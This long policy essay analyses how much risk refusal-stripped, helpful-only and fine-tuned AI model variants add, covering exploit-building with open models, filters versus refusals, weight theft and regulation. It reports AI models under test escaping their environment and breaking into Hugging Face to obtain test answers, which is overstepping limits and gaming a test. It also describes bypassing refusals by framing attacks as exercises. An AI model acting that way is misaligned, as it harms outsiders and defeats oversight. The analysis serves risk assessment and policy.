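If an open model as capable as Mythos Preview were as dangerous as some people feared, there should be signs of it by now. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said in April that Mythos in criminal hands "would be an actual disaster". In early October, more than a month after the GLM-5.3 weights came out, Nathan Lambert wrote that there was "little public evidence that much has changed". He also suggested that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos openly in April. There would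 have been more attacks, but as an acceleration rather than a sudden change in the level of risk.

A wave of disclosures then revealed critical flaws in widely used software, including GitLab, and people began to call it "Black October". Hackers were also suspected of stealing billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. On October 30, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) partly revised the claim. Lambert still largely stood by it but was "nervous about it", conceded that "fine" had been too vague, and gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability. He now expects a forced and expensive change in how the industry handles software, but still distinguishes between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing.

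The October events support the revision only weakly. A disclosure means that somebody found a flaw and reported it, usually so that others could fix it, so a surge in disclosures could come from defenders using AI as easily as from attackers. A disclosure also doesn't necessarily show whether a model found the flaw, or which model. Lambert sees the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system is working, and points out that cryptocurrency firms had suffered large thefts long before these events.

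*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), from Epoch AI, provides more direct evidence of what an attacker could do. The researchers used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox in the interval between Mozilla publishing a security fix and users receiving it. The model identified the flaw from each fix, then built a web page that could read files on any visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, for about $1,000 of computing each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. The same approach failed against Chrome, though the researchers spent around $100,000 trying.

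They used the original model, presented the work as a security exercise, and met no refusals from Z.ai or any other company that hosts the model. Irregular also met no refusals when it tested the official release on 13 attack scenarios, three of which the model completed. A refusal-stripped copy could have added very little to either result. If criminals start carrying out attacks like these, most of the responsibility will lie with the release of GLM-5.3 and the training that made it more capable, and less with the hobbyists who removed its refusals.

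The Firefox attacks cost more than the $1,000 figure suggests. The researchers spent over $100,000 in all, including on a realistic test environment and early experiments. A criminal would also have to bring victims to the page and make money from the stolen files. But one person can do the preparation for many others, just as one person can convert a model for others to use. Publishing a working set-up might help novices more than publishing another refusal-stripped copy.

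### Tracing an attack to a modified model

To attribute an attack to a variant, an investigator would have to show that a model did a substantial part of the work, identify the model, and show that the attacker used a modified copy of it. The investigator would then have to give the original model the same requests, because the variant made no difference if the original would have complied.

The best evidence of which model an attacker used would probably be a computer with the weights still on it, because police could compare the files with published variants. Saved conversations, the records of a service that rents out a variant, or leaked messages between attackers could also help. The malicious code would be much less useful, because several models could have written it. A refusal-stripped copy also has almost exactly the same knowledge as the original, so the two would tend to write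 similar programs.

Such evidence is scarce because nobody else sees what happens on a private machine. Saxe argues that attackers who used closed models worked in a "panopticon", where the developer logged every request and could later expose their methods and targets. A capable open model lets them avoid this. So much of what the public knows about criminals' use of AI comes from companies' reports on the misuse of their own closed models, such as Anthropic's reports on hackers and spies who used Claude.

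A prominent AI attack of 2026 did not involve a published variant. In July, Hugging Face disclosed that an intruder had got into part of its systems through a malicious dataset. It said an autonomous AI agent system had driven the campaign "end to end" (Gil, 2026, *Hugging Face*). According to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026), the attack came from a model that OpenAI was testing, which had broken in on its own. OpenAI was running that model and could answer for it, but investigators would have no such company to turn to if an attack came from a private copy of an open model.

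The lack of attributed attacks therefore puts only a loose upper limit on the possible harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators can identify a modified model in 2% of the attacks that use one. If there had been 50 such attacks, there would be a 36% chance that investigators had identified none. With 200 attacks, the chance would be about 2%. Having no attributed attacks would then be good evidence against there having been hundreds, but almost no evidence against a few dozen.

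### The benefit to defenders

Any harm that a variant prevents has to be subtracted from the hazard it adds. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 during the July attack because a commercial model had refused to help. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, according to The Next Web, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang, for example, can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can change its defenses.

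Others think the spread of these models is inevitable and want to concentrate on defence. A column in Lawfare calls trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments tighten security instead. Saxe wants defenders to have the best closed models even if some attackers get access too. But the Glasswing results suggest that a delay of a few months is worthwhile even if every model eventually spreads, provided defenders use the time to fix weaknesses.

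Open models have advantages for this work. UK AISI notes that an organisation can run one without sending any data to the developer, which matters to a company examining its own weaknesses, and that some safety research is impossible without the weights. But the original model, without modification, provides most of these benefits. The Epoch researchers, for example, used unmodified GLM-5.3 to find a previously unknown Firefox flaw, which Mozilla fixed on October 27.

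A refusal-stripped copy helps defenders most when their work looks openly malicious, such as writing imitation ransomware to check whether a company's alarms detect it. A large security firm could convert a model itself, so a free copy mainly helps small teams with little money or experience. Among misusers, novices gain most for much the same reason. Nobody has measured how many of these small teams or novice misusers there are.

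## Closed weights: a variant outsiders cannot make for themselves

Skilled attackers gain almost nothing from a published variant of GLM-5.3, because they can make one from the original themselves. With a closed-weight model, they have no weights to modify, however much money and skill they have, so the second premise of the argument that a variant adds nothing is false. Unless they can jailbreak the model, they need access to a version that complies to get the help the original refuses.

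That version may stay inside the company, or a thief may copy its weights. An intruder may also gain access to it through the developer's service without copying the weights. Some developers let customers train their own versions. The variant adds a different amount of danger in each case, and some of the best-known less restricted models are not variants.

### Changed filters or changed weights

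Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, have the same weights, so neither is a variant of the other. They differ in their classifiers, which Anthropic describes as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse. When a classifier flags a request to Fable about hacking, biology or chemistry, the older, less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. In early use, more than 95% of sessions never triggered this. Anthropic removed the hacking classifiers for the security organisations that use Mythos 5, and planned a separate programme for biologists that would remove only the biology and chemistry classifiers.

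The two products perform almost identically when the filters aren't triggered. On one set of scientific tasks in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the November versions of Fable and Mythos score 74.6% and 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene.

The filters make a large difference in hacking. Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's hacking tests when the filters were set to block requests instead of passing them to Opus. It also complied with none of an outside partner's single requests for help with planning attacks, building exploits and evading defences, which the partner made both plainly and with 30 public jailbreaks. A bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours found no jailbreak that worked across many kinds of request, though UK AISI made progress towards one in a short test. An outsider who got hold of a Mythos account would therefore gain nearly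 the full difference between the two products without any change to the weights.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber, by contrast, is a variant in the strict sense. According to *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI made it by further training its general-purpose model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to refuse less and perform better at specialised security work. OpenAI's developer page *Daybreak Red* lists it as a separate model that requires its own approval. OpenAI also gives approved defenders the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol without its outer filters, under the name Daybreak Blue. OpenAI tested all three versions on requests for advanced hacking help, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits.

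| Version | What OpenAI changed | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Nothing | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | Outer filters | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Weights | 95.0% |

Removing the filters raised the completion rate by half a percentage point, and changing the weights raised it by another 93 points. With its original weights, the model refused nearly all of these requests, so the filters had little left to block. The figures therefore don't show how much the filters would block if the model complied.

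Compared with Sol, the variant had mixed results on hacking tests, not a 93-point improvement. It did better on ExploitGym and at finding unknown flaws and judging their severity. It did worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter reports, and Sol did best on ExploitBench under the standard limit of 300 turns. Sol evidently attempts exploit work presented as a test exercise, though it refuses similar work otherwise. A Daybreak Blue customer who described an attack as an exercise might therefore get much of the same help from Sol as from the variant, as CAISI's testers did with the original GLM-5.2.

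OpenAI rated the hacking danger of both models "High" but not "Critical". The rating depends on capability, so it doesn't account for one model completing about 63 times as many of these requests as the other.

### Staff, contractors and agents inside the company

Companies usually don't sell the least restricted versions of their models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that Anthropic had helpful-only versions of Mythos Preview alongside the standard model during training. Anthropic used one in a trial of how much the model helped people with virology protocols, comparing its users with people who had an older model or no AI.

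As long as a helpful-only model stays inside the company, outsiders gain nothing from it. But most employees who can send requests to a model can't copy or alter its weights, so they can't make a helpful-only version themselves either. Access to one gives them help that the standard model would refuse. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* warns that employees or contractors may misuse internal models, copy them or maliciously modify them, possibly for a foreign government or a criminal organisation. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use their own unreleased systems, discusses limiting access to select teams based on expertise, security clearance or seniority, and concludes that this could reduce the risk but not remove it.

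The number of insiders can be large. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological weapons filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even someone trying to make a known weapon. The setting that switched off the filters also kept flagged conversations from reaching any reviewer.

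Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the conversations for harmful biology, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring if Sonnet 5 missed little, but Anthropic also concluded that it was now more likely to have similar gaps it didn't know about.

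The fault was in the filters, so any refusals trained into the models' weights should still have worked. With a helpful-only model, the contractors would have faced neither filters nor refusals. If one person in 10,000 would try to misuse such a model (an invented figure), a group of 50,000 would contain five such people.

Companies also let AI agents use their models, and an agent can do damage without being asked to. In July, as the previous section mentioned, a model under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. ThreatDown, a security company's site, summarises OpenAI's explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model were taking a hacking test, with reduced refusals and without the public service's filters. They got onto the open internet through a previously unknown flaw in an internal tool, then worked out that Hugging Face probably held the test answers. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber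 wasn't involved.

Anthropic had similar incidents, in which Claude models it was testing without safeguards against hacking got into real systems. According to a letter from members of Congress, published by Rep. Casar's office, the earliest happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes changes to the company's containment and monitoring, and new practices for outside testers.

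These incidents show that a less restricted model can harm outsiders without leaving the company, but they don't show how much of the harm came from the missing refusals. A model trained to refuse malicious requests might still have broken in, because nobody had made a malicious request. To find out, a developer would have to rerun the same tests in a sealed environment with the ordinary refusals restored.

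### The case for guarding the helpful-only model most closely

Complying more often can't give a helpful-only model an ability it lacks. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on running an influence campaign, the finished model refused, and a helpful-only version fell well short of being able to run one by itself. In that field, the helpful-only version added little that an experienced propagandist would want.

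The situation is different in fields where the model is already strong. Anthropic thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards can significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical or biological weapons. To get that help, someone using Fable 5 has to get past both the filters and the trained refusals, and someone using Mythos 5 still has to get past the refusals. A helpful-only version that runs without filters gives the help to anyone who can send it a request. That version may be the most hazardous thing a company owns, even though every dangerous fact it contains is also in the company's public product.

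One objection is that a thief wouldn't care whether they stole the helpful-only model or the original. RAND, a research organisation that studied how to protect model weights, writes that someone who stole them would have a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". Filters don't come with the weights, and trained refusals are easy to remove, as The Irish Times and Anthropic have both reported of open models. Having to remove refusals is unlikely to stop a group that could break into a leading AI company. On this view, locking away the helpful-only model does little good if the company is careless with the original.

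The objection seems right about the weight files, and the original's weights need the same protection as the variant's. But far more people can send requests to a model than can copy its weights. The original's refusals are a real obstacle to people who can only send requests, because they can't remove them. A company should therefore store both sets of weights equally securely and let fewer people use the helpful-only variant than the original.

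### If someone steals the weights

How much danger a stolen variant adds depends on what else the thief took and whether the thief publishes it. The table covers the case where the stolen variant ends up on the internet, using the earlier invented example of 1,110 would-be misusers.

| What outsiders already have | Expected misusers before the variant leaks | After | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 0 | 139 | 139 |
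| The stolen original | 49 | 139 | 90 |
| The stolen original and a stripped copy that somebody made from it | 139 | 139 | 0 |

If the thief took only the variant, all of the added danger comes from it, even when the users are experts, because they have no original to convert themselves. If the original leaked as well, the variant only saves people the work of converting it. Even that advantage would probably not last, because a stolen leading model would attract at least as much interest as GLM-5.3, which outsiders modified within days.

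A thief who keeps the weights private gains less from the variant. A government agency that has stolen both versions saves a few thousand dollars in computing and perhaps some days of work. If it stole only the original, it can make its own variant, so deleting all the helpful-only copies would hardly have slowed it down.

However, a helpful-only model is also another file to steal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thief has a 1% chance each year of copying the original, and that the company keeps a helpful-only version on a separate testing system with its own, independent 1% chance of theft. The chance that at least one is stolen in a given year is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or 1.99%. The second file nearly doubles the risk of losing a dangerous model, as an exact copy of the original would. If the same defences protected both files, so that anyone who could reach one could reach the other,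 the second would add almost no risk of theft. Companies are often tempted to use a separate system because testing teams and outside evaluators need access to helpful-only models.

Stealing Fable's weights amounts to stealing Mythos. GPT-5.6 Sol, however, refuses 98% of OpenAI's advanced hacking requests even without filters, and a thief would still have to remove those refusals and train any additional skills.

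### Getting into the service without the weights

An intruder who steals only an account or a password doesn't get the weights, so even an expert can't turn the standard model into a compliant one. Access to a compliant variant therefore gives experts and novices alike the full difference between the two models. For someone with stolen access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, the completion rate on OpenAI's hacking requests would rise from 1.5% to 95.0%. The gain would be smaller if they could already get some of those requests completed by rewording them or using another model.

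Outsiders have got into a restricted model. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, and was soon investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*). According to IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), a small group got in on the day of the announcement using well-known techniques. Mythos Preview had no public version at the time, so the group gained a more capable model as well as a less restricted one.

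Anthropic's August disclosures may describe the same episode. The Next Web reports that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's service and used models outside their assigned work. They had access to Mythos Preview without biological filters for about two weeks. Nobody took the weights, and Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

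Lindner, an industry expert, told Fortune (2026) that if a random online forum could get access, China must already have it. This is a guess, because the forum's success shows only that one vendor's restrictions were weak. A capable intelligence service could also have discovered that weakness, but the forum's success does not show that one did.

Losing control of an account is much less serious than losing the weights, because the developer can cut off the account's access or withdraw the model from everyone. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* reports that in June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic switched both off for all customers. Anthropic later restored them.

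But the developer can't take back what the model has already produced. Epoch's researchers got a working Firefox attack out of GLM-5.3 in as little as 12 hours, and two weeks with a stronger model might yield many exploits that keep working until the flaws are fixed. Fast detection therefore matters more than the ability to withdraw the model. OpenAI's precautions for its Daybreak programme include identity checks, monitoring and, since September, hardware security keys for all individual accounts, so a stolen password alone isn't enough to log in.

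There is little sign so far that criminals have used restricted models. In cases from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic (2026) found malicious activity on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but none on Fable or Mythos. This is Anthropic's own account, and it covers only activity the company noticed. Until April, no one reviewed flagged conversations on its contractor platforms, so malicious users there could have gone unnoticed. The April intruders also used Mythos Preview without permission, which Anthropic evidently doesn't count as malicious.

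### When customers can train the model

Customers of a fine-tuning service can change a closed model, which other outsiders cannot do. Unlike people who hold open weights, though, they need the developer to accept their training examples.

The developer's inspection of those examples sometimes fails. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) showed that fine-tuning through such a service can produce a helpful-only model that gives detailed, high-quality answers. Moderation had blocked some earlier attempts, and other attempts had removed only some of the refusals or made the answers worse.

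The more reliably inspection catches harmful jobs, the more a ready-made variant would add for these customers. If inspection never caught anything, skilled customers could make their own variants, and a ready-made one would mostly help novices, as with open weights. If it caught every harmful job, the variant would add the full gap, as it does for other outsiders. If the developer caught nine harmful jobs in ten and banned the account each time, an attacker would need ten accounts on average to succeed once. That would deter many people, but somebody who finds training examples that pass inspection can reuse them, so the developer also has to catch the variant when it is being used.

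The provider's filters have a good chance of still blocking harmful requests, because fine-tuning changes the weights and leaves the filters alone. If a customer stripped the refusals from GPT-5.6 Sol through a fine-tuning service, OpenAI could still run its outer filters on every request, though they would have much more to block than they did in OpenAI's test.

The customer also can't publish the variant's weights. They could sell access to it, but all the buyers' requests would go through the developer's machines, and the developer could cut them all off by closing one account. A variant made this way can do a good deal of harm through one user, but it can't spread like the thousands of copies on Hugging Face. OpenAI plans to restrict new fine-tuning jobs from January 2027, which will leave fewer customers able to make such a variant.

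### After an equal open model comes out

If a developer releases an open-weight model with the same abilities as a closed variant, the variant's added hazard falls, although the variant itself hasn't changed. The same happens when the closed original leaks. In the invented example, the variant's leak goes from adding 139 misusers to adding 90, and then to adding none once everyone who wants a stripped copy of the open model can find one. The 139 misusers still exist, but they result from the open release and the work of whoever converted the open model.

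Anthropic uses the same reasoning in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw from December 2021. If a jailbreak had got a model to find the flaw when no other tool could, it would have rated as severe. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so a jailbreak that produced the same behaviour today would rate zero.

An open model may catch up at one task but not at another. Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5 in August, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters.

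| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (triggering known flaws) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (turning flaws into attacks) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym tasks in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym tasks in six hours | 130 | 247 |

After GLM-5.3's weights came out, someone who stole Mythos 5 would have been no better at triggering known flaws than someone who downloaded GLM-5.3 for free. The stolen model would still have been more useful for building attacks. Mythos 5 completed almost twice as many ExploitGym tasks as GLM-5.3 in six hours, and GLM-5.3 completed fewer in six hours than Mythos 5 did in two.

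Closed models have also improved. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of known flaws in one of its tests, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. Most of the added hazard from a company's helpful-only models is therefore likely to come from the newest one, during the months before an open model matches it. An older one may eventually need less protection, but its developer should first check that a stripped open model performs as well on the dangerous tasks, since a match on CyberGym would have been misleading for Mythos 5.

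## How laws and company policies treat modified models

Any rule that puts duties on the developers of dangerous models has to define when a modified copy becomes a new model and who is responsible for it. Counting every change as a new model would require a student who trained a chatbot to write like Jane Austen to file paperwork with the EU, while counting none would let a company train a harmless model to be good at hacking without taking on any new duties. Legislators have mostly drawn the line by computing power and AI companies by capability, but removing refusals takes little computing power and adds no capability.

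### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. Under the Act, modifying a model can create a new one, but the Act doesn't define when this happens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that, in principle, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The "indicative criterion" is that the modification used computing power "greater than a third of the training compute of the original model".

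The Commission sets a fixed threshold for modifiers who can't find out or estimate how much computing power was used to train the original model. The threshold is a third of 10^25 operations if the original carries "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models, and a third of 10^23 if it doesn't. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk.

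Someone whose changes to an ordinary model cross the threshold has to document only the modification and the data used for it. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the modified version counts as one too, and whoever modified it must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission reasons that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a large change will affect the risk. This suggests that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller changes, which would include removing refusals.

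The rule applies only to anyone other than the original provider. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that the original provider's later work on the same pretraining run, including specialised fine-tuning, never creates a new model. GLM-5.3 would therefore count as the same model as GLM-5.2 if both came from one run, even though it is much better at hacking.

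The rule does not seem to have changed since July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes the EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act, none of which concerns the rule. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026.

### How far below the line refusal removal falls

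Training a leading model on 10,000 chips for four weeks, the low end of the range given earlier, takes 6.72 million chip hours. A third of that is 2.24 million. Anthropic's conversion of GLM-5.3 took about 2,200 chip hours, which the table compares with each version of the line. For the fixed lines, the table assumes a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the top speed of a common data-centre chip. Chips run slower than that in real training, so reaching those lines would take more hours than the table shows.

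| Line | Chip hours to reach it | Cost at $2 an hour | 2,200 hours as a share of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of the original's training, in the example above | 2,240,000 | $4.5 million | 0.1% |
| Fixed line, original with systemic risk | 926,000 | $1.9 million | 0.2% |
| Fixed line, any other original | 9,260 | $18,500 | 24% |

The conversion removed most of the model's refusals, yet under the main rule Anthropic could have repeated it a thousand times before reaching the threshold. Editing the weights directly may involve almost no training, so it would fall far below all of these thresholds. Oddly, under the last row, a modifier who can't estimate how much training the original received faces a much lower threshold than one who can, unless the original carries systemic risk.

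The rule also misses most variants trained to be more capable. A million dollars buys 500,000 chip hours, less than a quarter of the main threshold in this example. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a study of ways to improve finished models. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and most of the techniques raised test scores more than using five times the training compute would have. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently cross its threshold and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

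Computing power is a useful test partly because it is a single number that a developer can usually estimate without running evaluations. A threshold set as a fraction of the computing power used to train the original model also treats large and small models alike, since training on the same examples takes more computing power when the model has more weights. But a regulator can't observe how much computing power an unknown person used, and someone modifying a model can stay just below the threshold.

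Many hobbyists may fall outside the Act for a different reason. It covers models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge, and uploading one variant for fun may not count as commercial activity.

The July 2026 amendments ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban is due to apply from December 2, 2026, and doesn't depend on computing power. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, it extends to providers of general-purpose generators who fail to add reasonable safeguards. A company that stripped the safeguards from an image generator and offered it in the EU could break this rule even if the change took only a few minutes. The ban covers images, video and audio, so it wouldn't apply to a text model that explains how to write malware.

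### California's two approaches

SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made the original developer responsible for lightly modified copies of its model. It covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The bill's text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, defines a "covered model derivative" to include unmodified copies, copies modified without fine-tuning, and copies fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations. Fine-tuning beyond that limit would have produced a new covered model. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, the bill would have barred developers from releasing a model or derivative that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

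Assuming the same chip speed, Anthropic's conversion of GLM-5.3 used at most about 8 × 10^21 operations, less than a three-thousandth of SB 1047's limit. Under the EU rule, someone who makes a change this small does not become a new provider. Under SB 1047, the original developer would have remained responsible for the modified copy, provided the original model was large enough for the bill to cover.

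Holding the original developer responsible is reasonable for refusal-stripped variants of open models. If refusals are easy to strip, most of the danger comes from the decision to release the original, which only its developer makes. It is harder to justify for capability-trained variants. At $2 an hour, 3 × 10^25 operations would cost nearly $17 million, so the developer might have had to answer for a model that someone else had trained in virology at great expense. Williams and colleagues also warn that many duties on original developers would be impractical for open models and could lead developers to forbid modification altogether.

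SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that this total includes later fine-tuning and other modifications. A developer therefore can't stay under the threshold by dividing its training into stages. Stripping refusals adds almost nothing to the total, so it rarely changes whether a model is covered.

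The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill defines catastrophic risk as risk from a frontier developer's own "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. Releasing the weights is arguably deployment, and a developer can easily foresee that someone will remove the model's refusals, so modified versions may still belong in its risk assessment. The law also covers models that never leave the company. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that large developers must send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. That duty would cover a helpful-only model that staff use for testing, even though no outsider has modified it.

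### Company policies and capability

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers and lists capability thresholds first, meaning levels of ability at which a model would need new protections. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI judges its models by what they could do "even without safeguards in place". OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also sets capability levels at which models would need further mitigations, and the company commits to watching for them "throughout the model lifecycle". Anthropic relies on regular risk reports and, like OpenAI, has tested helpful-only models.

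If a company has properly tested its model without refusals, a refusal-stripped variant shouldn't reach a new capability threshold, because the test already covered everything the variant can do. The test result is the right basis for deciding whether to release the weights and how closely to guard them, but a poor guide to who should have access to the variant. For example, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber the same rating for hacking, even though GPT-5.6-Cyber is far more compliant.

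Capability tests are better suited to variants trained for capability, but only help if someone runs them. OpenAI ran them for gpt-oss before release, but no company's policy binds outsiders who later train its open models. Companies also assess their own models. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, criticises that framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

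Regulators could measure the change in a model directly. In a study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose scoring the original and the variant on several broad capabilities and adding up the differences:

**distance = sum, over all capabilities, of the absolute difference between the two models' scores**

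A variant would count as a new model if its distance from the original exceeded a limit set by policymakers. A refusal-stripped variant's distance would be close to zero, no matter how many more requests it complied with.

Their alternative, comparing the two models' answers question by question, could also miss the change. Suppose a model is asked a multiple-choice question about nerve agents and assigns a 90% probability to beginning a refusal, 8% to answer A and 2% to answer B. After its refusals are stripped, it assigns 80% to A and 20% to B. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend counting only the probability that falls on the listed answers, which makes the split 80 to 20 in both cases, so the two models would look identical on that question. The researchers acknowledge that a model's capabilities may stay the same while its "propensities (and hence risk)" change, and suggest measuring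 propensities in future work.

Williams and colleagues outline a rule that would cover both kinds of variant, but only when the original model is already regulated. Modifiers would have to register and show that the risk remained acceptable if they had knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards, or had other reasons to think the risk might be unacceptable, such as a large improvement in the model's abilities in a dangerous field. A hospital that removed refusals by accident would be exempt because it didn't know, which unfortunately gives it a reason not to test.

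### When a rival has released something as dangerous

Company policies sometimes also apply a marginal-risk test, which compares a model with what is already available. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

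OpenAI's adjustment clause is hard to apply to modified models. Suppose a rival releases an open-weight model that refuses nearly every harmful request, and a hobbyist removes the refusals within days. A dangerous model without safeguards is now available, but no frontier developer released it that way. If OpenAI counted only the original release, it would ignore the version attackers can use, but if it counted the stripped copy, almost any sufficiently dangerous open-weight release could justify an adjustment.

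A company's judgment about overall risk also depends on which tasks it compares. A company with a model like Mythos 5 could cite GLM-5.3's equal skill at triggering known flaws to justify relaxing safeguards that still helped stop people from building attacks. Staying slightly more protective than the weakest rival wouldn't prevent the race to the bottom described earlier.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the policy now takes more account of rivals. Version 3.4 (2026), in effect since July, includes an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the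 company's risk reports should disclose when a model is dangerous in absolute terms even if it adds little marginal risk. Readers who know both the absolute and the marginal risk can see how much of the reassurance depends on rivals' behaviour.

### The case for leaving small modifiers alone

By early 2025, Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models, many apparently modified versions of others. Most of their makers intend no harm, and many are students, researchers or small firms. Williams and colleagues point out that regulation tends to burden small firms most, and that these firms may abandon useful work or ignore the rules. A regulator would also need far more staff to supervise thousands of modifiers than a few large developers. Modifiers often know too little about how the original model was made to judge its risks, and a safety assessment by someone without expertise may be worth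 very little. The European Commission gives similar reasons for its high threshold, which it says lets most developers build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden".

These are good arguments against regulating every modification. They are weaker against a rule that covers only the most capable models, and only changes that deliberately remove safeguards or add dangerous skills, because few small modifiers make such changes. Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance and duties on original developers, and add direct rules for modifiers only if serious harm continued. Waiting is risky with open weights, because nobody can recall a variant once it has spread.

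Even a narrow rule would do little to stop hobbyists from stripping refusals from older models, because anyone denied one copy can download another. It could do more about the first stripped copy of a new leading model, if the regulator could find its maker within days. The best target is probably a company like the biology start-up in METR's example, which spends millions making an open model better at virology and then publishes the weights. Regulators can find such a company, it can afford testing, and penalties could deter it, but it may still fall below the EU's threshold.
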